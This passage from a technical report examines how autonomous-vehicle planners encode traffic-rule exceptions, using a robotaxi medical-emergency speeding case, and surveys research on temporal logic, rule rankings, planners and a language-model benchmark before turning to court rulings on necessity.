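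STL also gives each trajectory a score, called its robustness, which is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates the formula. For the 50 km/h limit, the robustness at any moment is 50 − v, where v is the car's speed in km/h. A car at 45 km/h scores 5, and a car at 70 km/h scores −20. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, while "eventually" and "once" take the highest.

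Because the score for "always" depends only on the worst moment, a car that reaches 70 km/h for one second and a car that holds 70 for eleven minutes both score −20. Multiplying minutes by excess speed, as Censi and colleagues do, would give them different scores. A designer who cares about how long a violation lasts has to measure that separately.

### How researchers have encoded exceptions

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, set out a procedure for turning legal text into LTL and apply it to the German road traffic regulations (StVO) for dual carriageways. They split each rule into a premise (when the rule applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must do). They then look for exceptions in the law and add the negation of each one to the premise. For example, section 5 forbids passing on the right, but sections 7 and 7a allow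 it in dense traffic and in certain lanes. The premise of their formula therefore requires that traffic is not dense and that the car is not in one of those lanes.

In a rule of the form "if the premise holds, then the conclusion holds", the premise is false whenever an exception holds, so the car satisfies the rule whatever it does. Logicians call this trivial satisfaction.

A rule that seldom applies can look well obeyed if violations are measured against the whole recording rather than the time when the rule's premise holds. Esterle and colleagues checked six rules against recorded traffic at merging points in Germany and China. Their rule on safe lane changes applies only at the instant a car changes lane. Violations were negligible as a share of the whole recording, but about one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind.

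They also found that the law seems to be missing an exception. On motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let others merge one at a time. The StVO does not make the second rule an exception to the first, so the two contradict each other. A programmer who meets such a gap has to guess what the legislator intended or ask for a change in the law.

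Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has encoded more of the StVO in MTL. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, cover nine motorway rules from sections 1, 3, 4, 7, 7a, 11, 12 and 18. They also used the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Their speed rule combines four limits:

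- the posted limit;
- the speed at which the car can still stop within its field of view;
- the maximum for that type of vehicle;
- the speed from which it can slow down for a lower limit ahead without braking abruptly.

The speed rule has no exceptions, so a car that exceeds the posted limit on the way to a hospital still breaks it.

Their rule on following distance does have an exception, which is the closest published model for a temporary medical one. When another vehicle cuts in, it leaves the car behind with too small a gap through no fault of its own. The rule's premise therefore uses the "once" operator to exclude the 3 seconds after a cut-in begins. The exception then ends automatically, and the car must have restored the gap by that time.

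Maierhofer and colleagues tested the motorway rules on more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, most of them on German motorways. About 63% kept a safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limit, and 37% obeyed all the rules tested. The formulas therefore work on real traffic data, though a court might not allow the same exceptions.

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, add five rules for junctions, mainly from sections 8, 9, 37, 39 and 41. Their red-light rule has an exception for a green arrow sign, which in Germany lets drivers turn right on red after stopping. They put the exception in the rule's premise, so the rule does not apply to a car that turns right at such a sign. A separate rule makes the car give way to traffic with priority. But none of the five formulas checks that the car stopped first, so the exception also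 drops a condition that the law attaches to the permission. A medical exception could lose its cap in the same way.

The group checked the junction rules on more than 2,000 road users, some recorded at two real junctions and others simulated. They also built scenes by hand for situations the other data might lack, such as a car running a red light. They left out signals from police officers, who can override a traffic light. An officer's wave is like a medical claim in that the permission comes from a person, not from the road layout.

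*Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Manas and Paschke, 2023) puts the exception in the formula's conclusion instead. It starts from the red-light rule in section 37 of the StVO and adds an exception that lets cars make way for emergency vehicles, based on section 35 and the Vienna Convention. The formula requires that whenever the car is at a junction with a red light, either it stops before the line, or a priority vehicle is behind it and it crosses the line. A car that crosses to let an ambulance through therefore satisfies the rule.

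They tested this exception and one other, which makes a car stop at a green light when a pedestrian is crossing. For each, they used two scenes from CommonRoad, a library of driving scenarios. In one scene the car acted on the exception, and in the other they altered its path so that it did not. The monitor distinguished the two. Evaluating a rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, which they think may be too slow for use on the road. They also assumed that the system detects exception situations correctly, which is the hardest part for a medical claim.

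### Rules that defeat other rules

In defeasible logic, a more specific rule can defeat a general rule without changing it. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) describes how Hanif Bhuiyan and colleagues encoded the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in this way. They handle exceptions and conflicts by setting priorities among the rules, according to *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021). To check the encoding, they simulated overtaking manoeuvres, tested whether the system could tell when overtaking was safe, and asked domain experts to interpret the simulations.

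A medical exception could use three rules:

1. Driving above 50 km/h is forbidden.
2. Driving above 50 km/h is permitted in a medical emergency.
3. Driving above 65 km/h is forbidden.

The second rule defeats the first, and the third defeats the second. In an emergency, a car may travel at 60 km/h, because the third rule does not apply at that speed, but not at 70 km/h. These priorities determine which conclusion follows from the rules, whereas the ranking in a rulebook is used to compare how badly trajectories break the rules. Defeasible logic in this simple form therefore forbids 70 km/h without measuring how far the car is over the limit. Its advantage is that a legislator can add an exception without rewriting the general rule, much as happens in real traffic codes.

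Collenette and colleagues built a broader but less precise system, RoTRA, which advises a car on Britain's Highway Code. They analysed all 307 rules by hand and wrote 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They tagged each Prolog rule "standard" or "emergency". The car sends RoTRA a description of its situation with one of these tags, and RoTRA returns advice only from rules with the same tag. Few of the Code's rules apply in emergencies, so a car that sends the emergency tag loses most of the advice at once. It could lose the red-light rule along with the speed limit, even if a patient needs only a little extra speed.

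RoTRA was tested in a simple simulation with a traffic light, an overtaking manoeuvre and a right turn. None of these tests involved an emergency.

### Two forms of an emergency speed rule

The chest-pain case shows how much depends on the wording. Suppose that the limit is 50 km/h and the car drives at 70, as it would on the 11-minute trip. The first form of the rule drops the limit during an emergency:

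always (if there is no emergency, then v ≤ 50)

The second form raises it by 15 km/h:

always (if there is no emergency, then v ≤ 50; and if there is an emergency, then v ≤ 65)

The allowance of 15 km/h is smaller than the 20 km/h cap used earlier, so the car at 70 exceeds it. To calculate robustness, the designer also has to give the yes/no condition "emergency" a score. A common choice is a very large positive number when it is true and a very large negative number when it is false. The two forms then give these scores:

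| Speed (km/h) | No emergency, either form | Emergency, limit dropped | Emergency, limit raised to 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −10 | very large | 5 |
| 70 | −20 | very large | −5 |
| 100 | −50 | very large | −35 |

In the first form, the rule is trivially satisfied at any speed when the emergency condition holds, so it doesn't limit how fast the planner can go. If the system treats a passenger's false claim as an emergency, the car can drive at 100 km/h and the monitor will record no violation.

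In the second form, the car still breaks the rule at 70. The part about normal driving is trivially satisfied, but the part about emergencies scores 65 − 70 = −5. Because "and" takes the lower score, the whole rule scores −5. The planner can reduce the violation to zero by slowing the car to 65.

Raising the limit only partly solves the problem of false claims, however. A well-designed planner would drive at the emergency limit of 65 km/h, where the rule scores zero and counts as satisfied. If the claim was false, the car has driven 15 km/h too fast without a recorded violation. The second form limits how much speeding a false claim can excuse, but it hides any speeding up to 65 km/h, just as the first form does.

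A simple remedy is to keep the original rule running as well, but only for logging. It must not be able to reject the planner's trajectory. At 65 km/h, the log would show −15 under the ordinary limit and 0 under the emergency limit.

The designer could also move the exception to the conclusion, as Manas and Paschke do: always, either v ≤ 50, or there is an emergency and v ≤ 65. This gives a car at 70 the same −5 during an emergency and the same −20 otherwise. But the position of the exception can change the statistics. Suppose that an exception removes the limit entirely during emergencies, and that the company reports violations as a share of the time the rule applied. A car drives for 100 minutes, 11 of them under emergency claims, and exceeds the normal limit for 2 of the other 89. If the exception is in the premise, the company reports 2 minutes out of 89, and a regulator can tell from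 the missing 11 minutes that something suspended the rule. If it is in the conclusion, the company reports 2 out of 100, and the 11 minutes look like ordinary compliance.

### Making the exception expire

Neither form says how long an emergency lasts. With a bare yes/no condition, a single press of a button could unlock speeding for the rest of the trip, or for the next passenger's trip if nobody reset it. The designer can prevent this by defining the condition more narrowly:

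emergency = (once confirmed within the last T minutes) and (the destination is a hospital)

This has the same structure as the exception for cut-ins in the motorway rules, with minutes in place of seconds. Suppose T is 10 minutes and somebody confirms the emergency as the car sets off. At 15 km/h over the limit, the trip to hospital takes between 11 and 14 minutes, so the exception runs out before the car arrives. Unless somebody confirms the emergency again, the car has to finish the trip within the normal limit. With a shorter T, the car would speed for less time on a false claim, but somebody would have to confirm the emergency more often, perhaps while also talking to the patient.

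The planner needs the exception's end time in advance, because the car's score drops from 0 to −15 if it is still driving at 65 km/h when the exception ends. The motorway encoding already requires cars to slow down in time for a lower limit ahead, and it defines braking harder than 2 m/s² as abrupt. At 2 m/s², a car takes about 2 seconds to slow from 65 to 50 km/h, so it should start braking at least 2 seconds before the exception ends.

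The "once" operator also has a weakness here. It looks for a confirmation in the past and ignores everything that has happened since. If the passenger admits after two minutes that the claim was a joke, the exception stays in force for another eight. The "since" operator solves this:

emergency = (not withdrawn since confirmed, within the last T minutes) and (the destination is a hospital)

The exception now ends as soon as someone withdraws the confirmation. Maierhofer and colleagues use "since" similarly in their junction rules, to check whether a car has been able to stop comfortably ever since the light turned yellow.

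It is safer to write the exception as a rule that looks backwards from the act of speeding and requires that, whenever v > 50, somebody has confirmed an emergency within the last T minutes. The formula "v ≤ 50 until confirmed" would also keep the car to the limit during the first part of the trip, before somebody confirms the emergency, but it requires that a confirmation comes at some point. A car that never speeds and never receives a confirmation would therefore break the rule.

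The hospital condition is easy to check because the mission planner already has the destination. Changing the destination ends the exception at once. The condition stops a passenger from speeding to an airport, but not a hospital employee who is late for a shift. It also excludes a patient whose best option is to meet an ambulance on the way. The designer could add a meeting point as a second permitted destination if the ambulance service has agreed to it.

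### What an auditor finds afterwards

The system in *Mind the Gaps*, which records violations first and evaluates excuses later, covers rules 170 to 183 of the Highway Code, which concern junctions. Its designers wrote the rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program translates into Prolog, and then ran them in a simulated road network with two junctions.

Simulated monitors represent traffic cameras or police. A monitor has access only to what is visible from outside the vehicle, such as its number plate, speed and position, and the colour of the traffic light. The validator, the program that later classes a violation as mitigated or punishable, may have more information about the vehicle.

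The paper mentions a medical emergency only briefly, as an explanation that might spare a speeding driver a penalty. In the chest-pain case, the same design would first record 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone and then consider the passenger's condition. The validator could use evidence that was unavailable during the trip, such as whether the hospital admitted the passenger.

The validator would still need a written permission for medical emergencies, but this method can be combined with an exception in the speed rule. The planner could use an exception with a speed cap and an expiry time, while a separate monitor checks the car against the ordinary limit. A later review would decide whether the emergency excused any violation.

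The encodings would leave an auditor with different evidence. Suppose that a car drives at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone after a false claim that the system accepted:

| Encoding | Result for the speed rule | Other evidence the system could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Limit dropped | Satisfied | The emergency condition was true |
| Limit raised by 15 km/h | Broken by 5 km/h | The emergency condition was true |
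| Defeasible logic, with the three rules above | Forbidden | Which rule defeated which |
| RoTRA, if no speed rule has the emergency tag | No advice about speed | The tag that the car sent |
| *Mind the Gaps*, with a medical permission added | Potential violation, then mitigated or punishable | The monitor's reading and the grounds for the excuse |

In the first row, an auditor who searches the log for violations would not find this trip. The auditor would have to search for emergencies instead, which would work only if the company had recorded them.

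In their survey, Manas and colleagues give an example of a record that a court could use, a log entry noting that a car went 0.2 metres over a lane boundary to avoid an obstacle and that this was within the accepted emergency deviation. An entry for a medical trip could give the highest excess speed, its duration, the destination, and the time and source of each confirmation. According to the survey, Manas and Paschke's system logs that a violation was legally permissible, but the original paper describes only a list of which conditions were true at each second. An auditor could work out from that list which exception applied, but the monitor would report only that the car complied.

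### Who decides that there is an emergency

A temporal-logic monitor takes as input whether there is an emergency, just as it takes the car's speed. Engineers can define physical inputs by measurement. Manas and Paschke, for example, count a car as stopped when its speed is within 0.1 m/s of zero, and as at the stop line when it is within a metre of it. No comparable measurement defines a medical emergency. Even Manas and Paschke's exception for emergency vehicles omits the check for a siren or blue light, for brevity.

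In RoTRA the car itself sends the emergency tag, and Collenette and colleagues assume it does so truthfully. They acknowledge that this may not hold in practice and cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently under test. A robotaxi company would have more reason to accept passengers' claims of an emergency too easily than to invent emergencies, since refusing a real one could lead to a death and very bad publicity. If its software set the tag whenever a passenger pressed a button, passengers could in effect decide when the speed limit applied.

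Sources that could establish whether there is an emergency include the passenger, a remote assistant, an ambulance dispatcher and, after the trip, the hospital. The name of the condition should match the source the designer chooses, such as "button pressed" or "confirmed by dispatcher", because a log can prove those facts. If a condition named "emergency" became true when someone pressed a button, the log would appear to prove that there was an emergency when it proved only that someone pressed the button.

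A paper in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes a project in which a carmaker, a law firm and the software company BTC Embedded Systems helped to encode 111 StVO rules for motorway driving. Because the law contains vague terms, each rule has two versions, one that detects only clear compliance and one that detects only clear violations. Neither version detects the doubtful cases in between.

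"Emergency" could also have two versions, a strict one that requires confirmation by a medical professional and a loose one that requires only a passenger's claim. If an emergency raises the limit to 65 km/h, a car at 60 clearly complies when a professional has confirmed the emergency, and clearly breaks the rule when nobody has claimed one. If there is a claim but no confirmation, the system reports neither result and passes the trip to a human reviewer. A car at 70 breaks the rule in every case, so nobody has to determine whether the passenger was ill.

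## Simulation experiments with planners that break lower-ranked rules

Researchers have built planners that break lower-ranked rules when they cannot follow every rule, and have tested them mostly in simulation. None of the experiments below includes a passenger who claims an emergency, but they show how strictly a planner can follow a ranking while computing fast enough to drive, and what a simulated car does when its designers relax a rule for a particular situation.

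### Early work on a golf cart

A minimum-violation planner looks for the trajectory that breaks the ranked rules least when no trajectory keeps them all. An early example is *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* by Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013). Their planner samples random positions on the road, joins them into drivable paths and searches for the path to the goal that breaks the rules least. In the fullest version, staying off the pavement ranked first, not crossing a solid centre line ranked second, and driving on the correct side and not crossing a dotted line shared third place. Travel time mattered only if two paths tied on every rule.

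The planner needed a long time to find good paths. In one simulation, its best path after 15 seconds crossed a solid line twice, and it took about 300 seconds to find one that crossed the line once. In another, its best path at first had a violation score of 28.3 on the third-ranked rules. After another minute of computing, it found one that scored 1.6 but took much longer to drive. The detour was the correct choice because travel time ranked last, but a passenger with chest pain would not want it.

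Reyes Castro and colleagues also ran a faster version on a driverless golf cart at the National University of Singapore. The cart, travelling at about 10 km/h, moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled car and then returned to its own lane.

### Packing a ranking into one number

To follow a strict ranking, a planner usually solves a sequence of optimisation problems, which is slow when there are many rules. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) reduce this sequence to a single problem.

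Halder and colleagues round the scores so that a negligible difference on a higher-ranked rule doesn't outweigh a large one on a lower-ranked rule. They divide each rule's possible violations into numbered intervals, and the planner compares only the interval numbers. Interval 0 contains only full compliance, so compliance never ties with a violation. Speeding by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h can fall in the same interval, while speeding by 10 km/h falls in a higher one.

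The planner then writes the interval numbers side by side in binary, with the highest-ranked rule on the left, and reads the result as one number. In an example from Halder and colleagues, avoiding collisions gets one binary digit, making progress gets three and staying in lane gets two. A trajectory with interval numbers 0, 1 and 1 becomes 0 001 01, which is 5. A trajectory that collides, with interval numbers 1, 4 and 0, becomes 1 100 00, which is 48. The planner chooses the trajectory with the lowest number. Halder and colleagues prove that this always gives the same order as comparing the interval numbers rule by rule, because each rule's interval number fits within its own digits and can't change those of a higher-ranked rule.

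The method can be applied to the chest-pain case, using the ranking that earlier selected the 11-minute trip: collisions, cap, red lights, delay, speed limit. Suppose the designer measures delay in one-minute intervals from the earliest possible arrival, at 9.5 minutes, and the speeding score in 100-point intervals. The table omits the collision digit, which is always 0 because none of the trips involves a collision.

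| Trip | Cap | Red lights | Delay | Speeding | Packed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful, 14 min | 0 | 00 | 101 | 000 | 40 |
| 20 km/h over, 11 min | 0 | 00 | 010 | 011 | 19 |
| 50 km/h over, 9.5 min | 1 | 10 | 000 | 101 | 389 |

The planner picks the 11-minute trip, as it did with exact scores. But if the designer used five-minute intervals for delay, the lawful trip and the 11-minute trip would tie, and the planner would pick the lawful trip because it involves less speeding. Since the choice of intervals can change the result, a regulator would need to approve them, as with risk thresholds.

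Halder and colleagues tested the effect of rounding in a simplified problem with eight rules and 10,000 random scenarios. Rounding caused less extra violation as they added intervals. For their driving tests, they gave each of the ten lower rules 31 intervals and scored the top two as pass or fail, so the packed number has 52 binary digits.

The driving tests used twelve rules. Rules on the car's physical limits and collisions ranked highest, followed by making way for an ambulance, keeping a safe distance, staying in lane, giving way at junctions and keeping to the speed limit. Traffic flow and comfort were near the bottom, and keeping to a schedule was last.

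On 1,750 CommonRoad scenarios, the planner took 0.38 seconds on average to find a trajectory. Solving rule by rule took 4.9 seconds and found no acceptable trajectory in 51.3% of the scenarios. Where it succeeded, the two methods produced trajectories of nearly the same quality. Halder and colleagues ran their tests on a powerful workstation, and even there 0.38 seconds is too long for the simulated car, which replans every 0.2 seconds. They have not yet tested the planner on a road.

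The planner keeps strict priority between rounded scores. It tries many random variations of steering and acceleration and gradually narrows them down, so it can miss the best trajectory when the number of attempts is limited. On the simplified problem, its answers were within 0.26% of the best possible score on average.

In one scenario, the simulated car is waiting to turn left at a busy junction when an ambulance comes up from behind. The car leaves its lane to let the ambulance pass, returns, and then brakes hard when an impatient driver cuts in front of it. The rule about ambulances outranks the rule about staying in lane, so the car breaks the lane rule for somebody else's emergency. The simulation labels the vehicle as an ambulance, and the planner accepts that label without checking it.

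The same scenario shows why the choice of violation metric matters. When Halder and colleagues scored lane departures only by how long they lasted, the car drove off the road and failed to return. Standard robustness scores only the worst moment and ignores duration. Their own metric combines the size of a violation with its duration. In an emergency, a metric based only on the worst moment would do little to make a speeding car slow down once it had reached its highest speed.

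### How a medical trip would reach this planner

Halder and colleagues use the minimum-violation planner as a fallback, which starts only if an ordinary planner finds no trajectory that keeps every rule. In the chest-pain case such a trajectory nearly always exists, because the car can drive to the hospital within the speed limit. The fallback would therefore almost never start unless the emergency were written as a rule that lawful driving could not satisfy.

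Their schedule rule could do this, although they do not suggest it. The planner plans only 3 seconds ahead, so it cannot compare arrival times at a hospital, but the rule requires the car to be at its scheduled position at the end of those 3 seconds. If the mission planner wrote a schedule for 70 km/h on a 50 km/h road, a car driving at the limit would end each 3-second plan about 17 metres short. Ranking the schedule rule above the speed limit would then make the car speed up.

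A car with a schedule still needs a cap. After waiting a minute at a red light, the car is more than a kilometre behind a 70 km/h schedule, which would then favour driving far above 70 km/h to catch up. The mission planner could restart the schedule after each stop, but the designer would still need the cap in case it failed to do so.

Halder and colleagues also recommend that a control instance, which could be a human safety operator or an automatic verification system, approve any trajectory that breaks rules on purpose. If it rejects the trajectory, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. For a medical trip, a remote assistant could approve the emergency once but could not approve a new trajectory every fifth of a second, so an automatic system would have to check each trajectory against the cap and the red-light rule.

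### A controller that plans ten times a second

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that gives up strict priority for faster computation. It sorts nine kinds of rule into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. At each step it takes the worst violation in each tier, squares it and multiplies it by a weight. The weights are 100 million for safety, 100,000 for regulation, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. The controller minimises the total together with other terms for smooth driving, so it can still break a higher-tier rule if the gain in lower tiers is large enough.

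The published settings imply that driving 20 km/h over the limit carries about the same penalty as coming 3 centimetres closer to another vehicle than the 3-metre minimum distance between centres. Safety therefore has much more weight than the speed limit, but a large enough speeding penalty can still outweigh a small breach of the minimum distance.

A medical emergency mode that let the car speed would be awkward to add, because the speed limit shares a tier and a weight with traffic lights. Lowering that weight would also reduce the penalty for running a red light, so the designer would first have to move the speed limit to its own tier. The safety tier would not reliably enforce a speed cap either, because a squared penalty gives very small violations almost no penalty. The controller never relaxes its limits on steering, acceleration and speed. Its top speed is 30 m/s (108 km/h), and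 an emergency cap could replace that figure for the length of a trip.

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the controller on 150 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recordings of real traffic. They favoured complicated scenes, and the simulated vehicles around the car reacted to what it did. On 16 safety and traffic rules, they measured the share of time steps without a violation:

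| Driver | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded human drive | 93.7% |
| The tiered controller | 93.6% |
| Simple controller that follows the route and the car ahead | 91.8% |
| Planner that picks the best of 15 candidate manoeuvres | 91.5% |

Some results were worse than the averages suggest. The controller kept to the speed limit 2.3 percentage points less often than the recorded drivers, and it strayed more often onto surfaces where cars should not drive. These failures occurred mainly in the scenarios where its path differed most from the human driver's.

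Hajieghrary and colleagues also tested whether the ranking itself made the difference. When they gave all four tiers the same medium weight, the shortfall against the human drivers grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. When they gave all four the highest weight, it was 1.03 points. Ranking the tiers therefore worked better than penalising all of them heavily, although the differences are small in absolute terms.

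The controller also logs how far it relaxed each rule at every step, which an auditor of an emergency trip would need. Hajieghrary and colleagues present the log as further evidence that violations fall on low-priority rules, but it is weak evidence because how often the controller relaxes a rule depends on how demanding the rule is as well as on its rank. The controller relaxed its rule on following the route in about 17% of steps, but relaxed the speed limit, which is in the same second tier, in only 1.6%. It relaxed the minimum distance to other vehicles, a safety rule, in 2.5%.

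The median computing time was 28 milliseconds, well within the 100 milliseconds between plans, but the slowest plan took 5.74 seconds. Hajieghrary and colleagues then set the solver to stop after 90 milliseconds and return its best answer so far, which cut the maximum to 104 milliseconds. About 12% of plans reached the 90-millisecond limit. The researchers do not claim that the controller is guaranteed to meet a deadline, and they have not tried it on a car's own computer.

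The three planners compare as follows, though their tasks and hardware differed too much for an exact comparison of speed:

| Planner | How strictly it keeps the ranking | Computing time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reyes Castro and colleagues | Strictly between ranks, if the search runs long enough | 15 to 300 seconds in simulation |
| Halder and colleagues | Strictly between rounded scores, if the search finds the best trajectory | 0.38 seconds on average |
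| Hajieghrary and colleagues | As a strong bias that other gains can outweigh | 0.028 seconds at the median |

### Learning when an exception applies

These planners keep the same ranking throughout a trip. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) changed the importance of rules during the drive, so their experiment is the closest of these to an unlock. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties.

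The experiment used 1,000 scenarios built in CARLA, a driving simulator. In each, an object blocks the car's lane somewhere along an 80-metre route, and the car has to leave the lane to get past. German law generally forbids crossing a solid line but makes an exception when the lane is blocked. The planner receives an overhead picture of the scene and chooses how far sideways the car should move. It was trained first on ordinary driving and then on the blocked lanes.

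The program loses reward for colliding, for leaving its lane and for leaving the road. If distances are in metres, it normally loses one point for each metre off the road. When the car approaches an obstacle, the penalties for leaving the lane and the road fall to a tenth of their normal size, while the collision penalty stays the same. The program gains 60 points for returning to the lane at the end of the route.

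This exception is broader than the law it models. The law allows the car to cross a line, but the training also reduced the penalty for leaving the road altogether. Because the penalty is only reduced, no distance off the road is ruled out. Cutting the speeding penalty to a tenth in a medical emergency would likewise reduce the penalty at every speed over the limit, without setting a maximum such as 20 km/h over.

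Bogdoll and colleagues tested the program with and without the reduced penalties. When the program controlled the accelerator and steering directly, it could not handle the scenarios, and the reduced penalties had no clear effect. It did much better when it chose whole trajectories, and better still when the reduced penalties were added. Even the best version did not complete every scenario, mostly because it returned to its lane too early.

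The experiments used the simulator's ground truth about where each obstacle was to decide when to lower the penalties, so the exception never depended on uncertain information. Bogdoll and colleagues note that a separate detection module could replace this ground truth. Building one for obstacles is realistic, because they appear in the images from which the program learns.

An emergency claim has no such trigger. Researchers could label simulated claims as real or false and cut the speeding penalty only for the real ones, but on the road the car would receive the same button press in both cases. A program trained this way would have to learn one response to all claims, suited to the share that was false in training. That response could be wrong if a different share of passengers' claims on the road were false.

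### Comparing a ranking with human choices

A planner can follow its ranking perfectly and still drive in a way that most people would reject. The *ScenicRules* benchmark, in which an ambulance on duty may rank progress above road compliance, includes a test of this. The benchmark has 19 rules in seven groups. Its default order puts rules that directly affect safety first, then road compliance, with progress and comfort last.

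The test uses the Reasonable Crowd dataset, which covers 92 traffic scenarios. Each scenario has several possible trajectories, and annotators chose which of two they preferred. The default ranking agreed with the majority in 80.9% of pairs, compared with 78.4% for an earlier rulebook and 82.3% for a machine-learning model trained on the human choices. There is little room to improve on 82.3%, because the typical annotator agreed with the overall preference only about 84% of the time.

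The researchers then let the order of the groups vary between scenarios, but always kept the direct safety rules on top. Agreement rose to 85.1% when they could swap only neighbouring groups and to 86.0% when they could swap any two. These figures measure fit to choices already recorded, because the search picked whichever order matched them best. They still suggest that people's priorities depend on the situation, which must be true for any medical unlock to make sense.

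In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car. The default ranking favoured swerving to leave them more room, but most people preferred the car to hold its course. The researchers attribute this preference to the pedestrians' responsibility for the lack of space. If people judge a violation partly by who caused the problem, they may be less tolerant of a speeding car that puts someone crossing the road lawfully at risk.

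The comparison cannot show how people would rank a passenger's need to hurry, because the researchers left out the progress and comfort groups, which the dataset did not allow them to score. They reason that this does no harm because the two groups rank last and would seldom decide a choice. But a medical unlock moves progress up the ranking, so the omission matters a great deal in that case. The ambulance example is an untested illustration, so it does not provide the missing evidence. It also bears more on driving against traffic than on speeding, because the road-compliance group concerns road layout, such as which side to drive on.

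Small changes in a rule's definition also affected the results. The default rule on keeping to the correct side requires the whole car to be on that side. When the researchers checked only the car's centre point, the ranking gave a different result for 69 pairs and agreement fell to about 79%.

### Searching for failures

*ScenicRules* also includes a program that searches for situations in which a driving system breaks its rules. The program varies details such as the speeds of other vehicles, runs the simulation, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next variation. The researchers ran 30 variations of each scenario, covering 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents they reconstructed from California's published collision reports.

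The score adds up a weight for every broken rule. Each weight is a power of two that depends on how many rules rank lower, much like the packed number of Halder and colleagues with a single digit per rule. A score of 0 means that the car kept every rule, and 1 means that it broke them all. The researchers tested two simple driving systems, one that follows a given path and one that learned to drive by trial and error:

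| Scenarios | Driving system | Runs with a broken rule | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Path follower | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| Common, vehicles only | Learned | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians | Path follower | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| Common, with pedestrians | Learned | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, no pedestrians or cyclists | Path follower | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| Near-accident, no pedestrians or cyclists | Learned | 96.5% | 0.252 |
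| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Path follower | 98.0% | 0.265 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Learned | 92.7% | 0.105 |

The search looks for scenarios that cause problems, and a run counts even if the car broke only a minor rule, so the high percentages are not failure rates for ordinary driving. The average scores are more informative, and the path follower's were far worse in near-accidents than in common traffic. Neither system used the ranking to plan, so the results show that the benchmark finds failures, but not whether a ranked planner would avoid them.

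The same kind of search would suit an emergency mode, because a cap that holds in a thousand ordinary trips may fail when a light changes late and a cyclist appears at the same time. The search can look for such combinations in simulation before they endanger patients or cyclists on the road.

### Language models and conflicting rules

Some developers want AI models that process both images and language to make driving decisions. Such a model could in principle weigh a passenger's request against the speed limit. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler skill, choosing the right action when traffic rules combine. Its roughly 70,000 multiple-choice questions are based on the driving rules of five countries and illustrated with simulated scenes. In the hardest questions, an obligation conflicts with a prohibition.

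The best of 14 models, GPT-5 pro, answered 86.9% of the single-rule questions correctly but only 44.2% of those with conflicting rules. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. GPT-5 pro reached 47.4% when given a written description instead of the images, so poor vision was not the main problem. Thirty human drivers scored above 98%. Extra training on similar questions raised one smaller model's score to 60.2% on questions with conflicting rules.

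All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe the strongest models of late 2026. The questions were also easier than a medical request in one respect, because a principle of priority settled each conflict and Ma and colleagues could use it to mark the answers. For a taxi passenger with chest pain, somebody would first have to decide which answer is right.

### Testing a passenger's claim in simulation

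Hajieghrary and colleagues used 150 scenarios of about 19 seconds each, or 47 minutes in total. The blocked-lane routes of Bogdoll and colleagues add up to 80 kilometres. Both experiments include far too little driving to measure how much more often a speeding car would crash.

The researchers could simulate whole trips to hospital through the same traffic, once within the law, once with speeding capped at 20 km/h over the limit and once without a cap. They would label some of the passengers' emergency claims false and hide the labels from the planner. For each version, they would record the minutes saved on real claims and the violations committed on false ones. They could also have the passenger withdraw the claim halfway, to check that the car slows down.

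Serious crashes would remain too rare to count directly, so the researchers would have to count near misses, such as times when a pedestrian had less than a second to get clear, and estimate from other data how many would end in a collision. The simulated pedestrians would also need to misjudge the speed of an approaching car as real ones do, because if they always stepped back in time, speeding would look safer than it is.

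## Court rulings on drivers who broke traffic law to reach hospital

Courts in several countries have ruled on whether a driver could break traffic law because a passenger was ill, injured or in danger. None of the cases involves a driverless car, but they show which facts courts look for before accepting an emergency as an excuse, and how many of those facts a driver could have known at the time.

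The reported cases are a selected sample, so they cannot show how often drivers' claims of an emergency are true or how often those drivers succeed. If a police officer believes a driver and lets the car go, the case never reaches court, and appeals tend to be about disputed points of law rather than typical facts. Several of the reported cases concern drunk drivers or threats of violence, so they are only indirect evidence about a speeding car with a sick passenger.

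### The English test for necessity

In England, the necessity defence excuses a driver who broke the law to avoid death or serious injury. The Court of Appeal set out the limits of this defence in *R v Conway* (1988), where a driver had acted on a passenger's alarm. Francis Conway was sitting in a parked car when two men in plain clothes approached, and one of his passengers screamed at him to drive off. A few weeks earlier, that passenger had narrowly escaped an attack in which another man was shot, and Conway said he thought the two men were killers. He sped away and drove through a no-entry sign. The men were police officers who wanted to speak to the passenger, and they said they had identified themselves. A jury convicted Conway of reckless driving.

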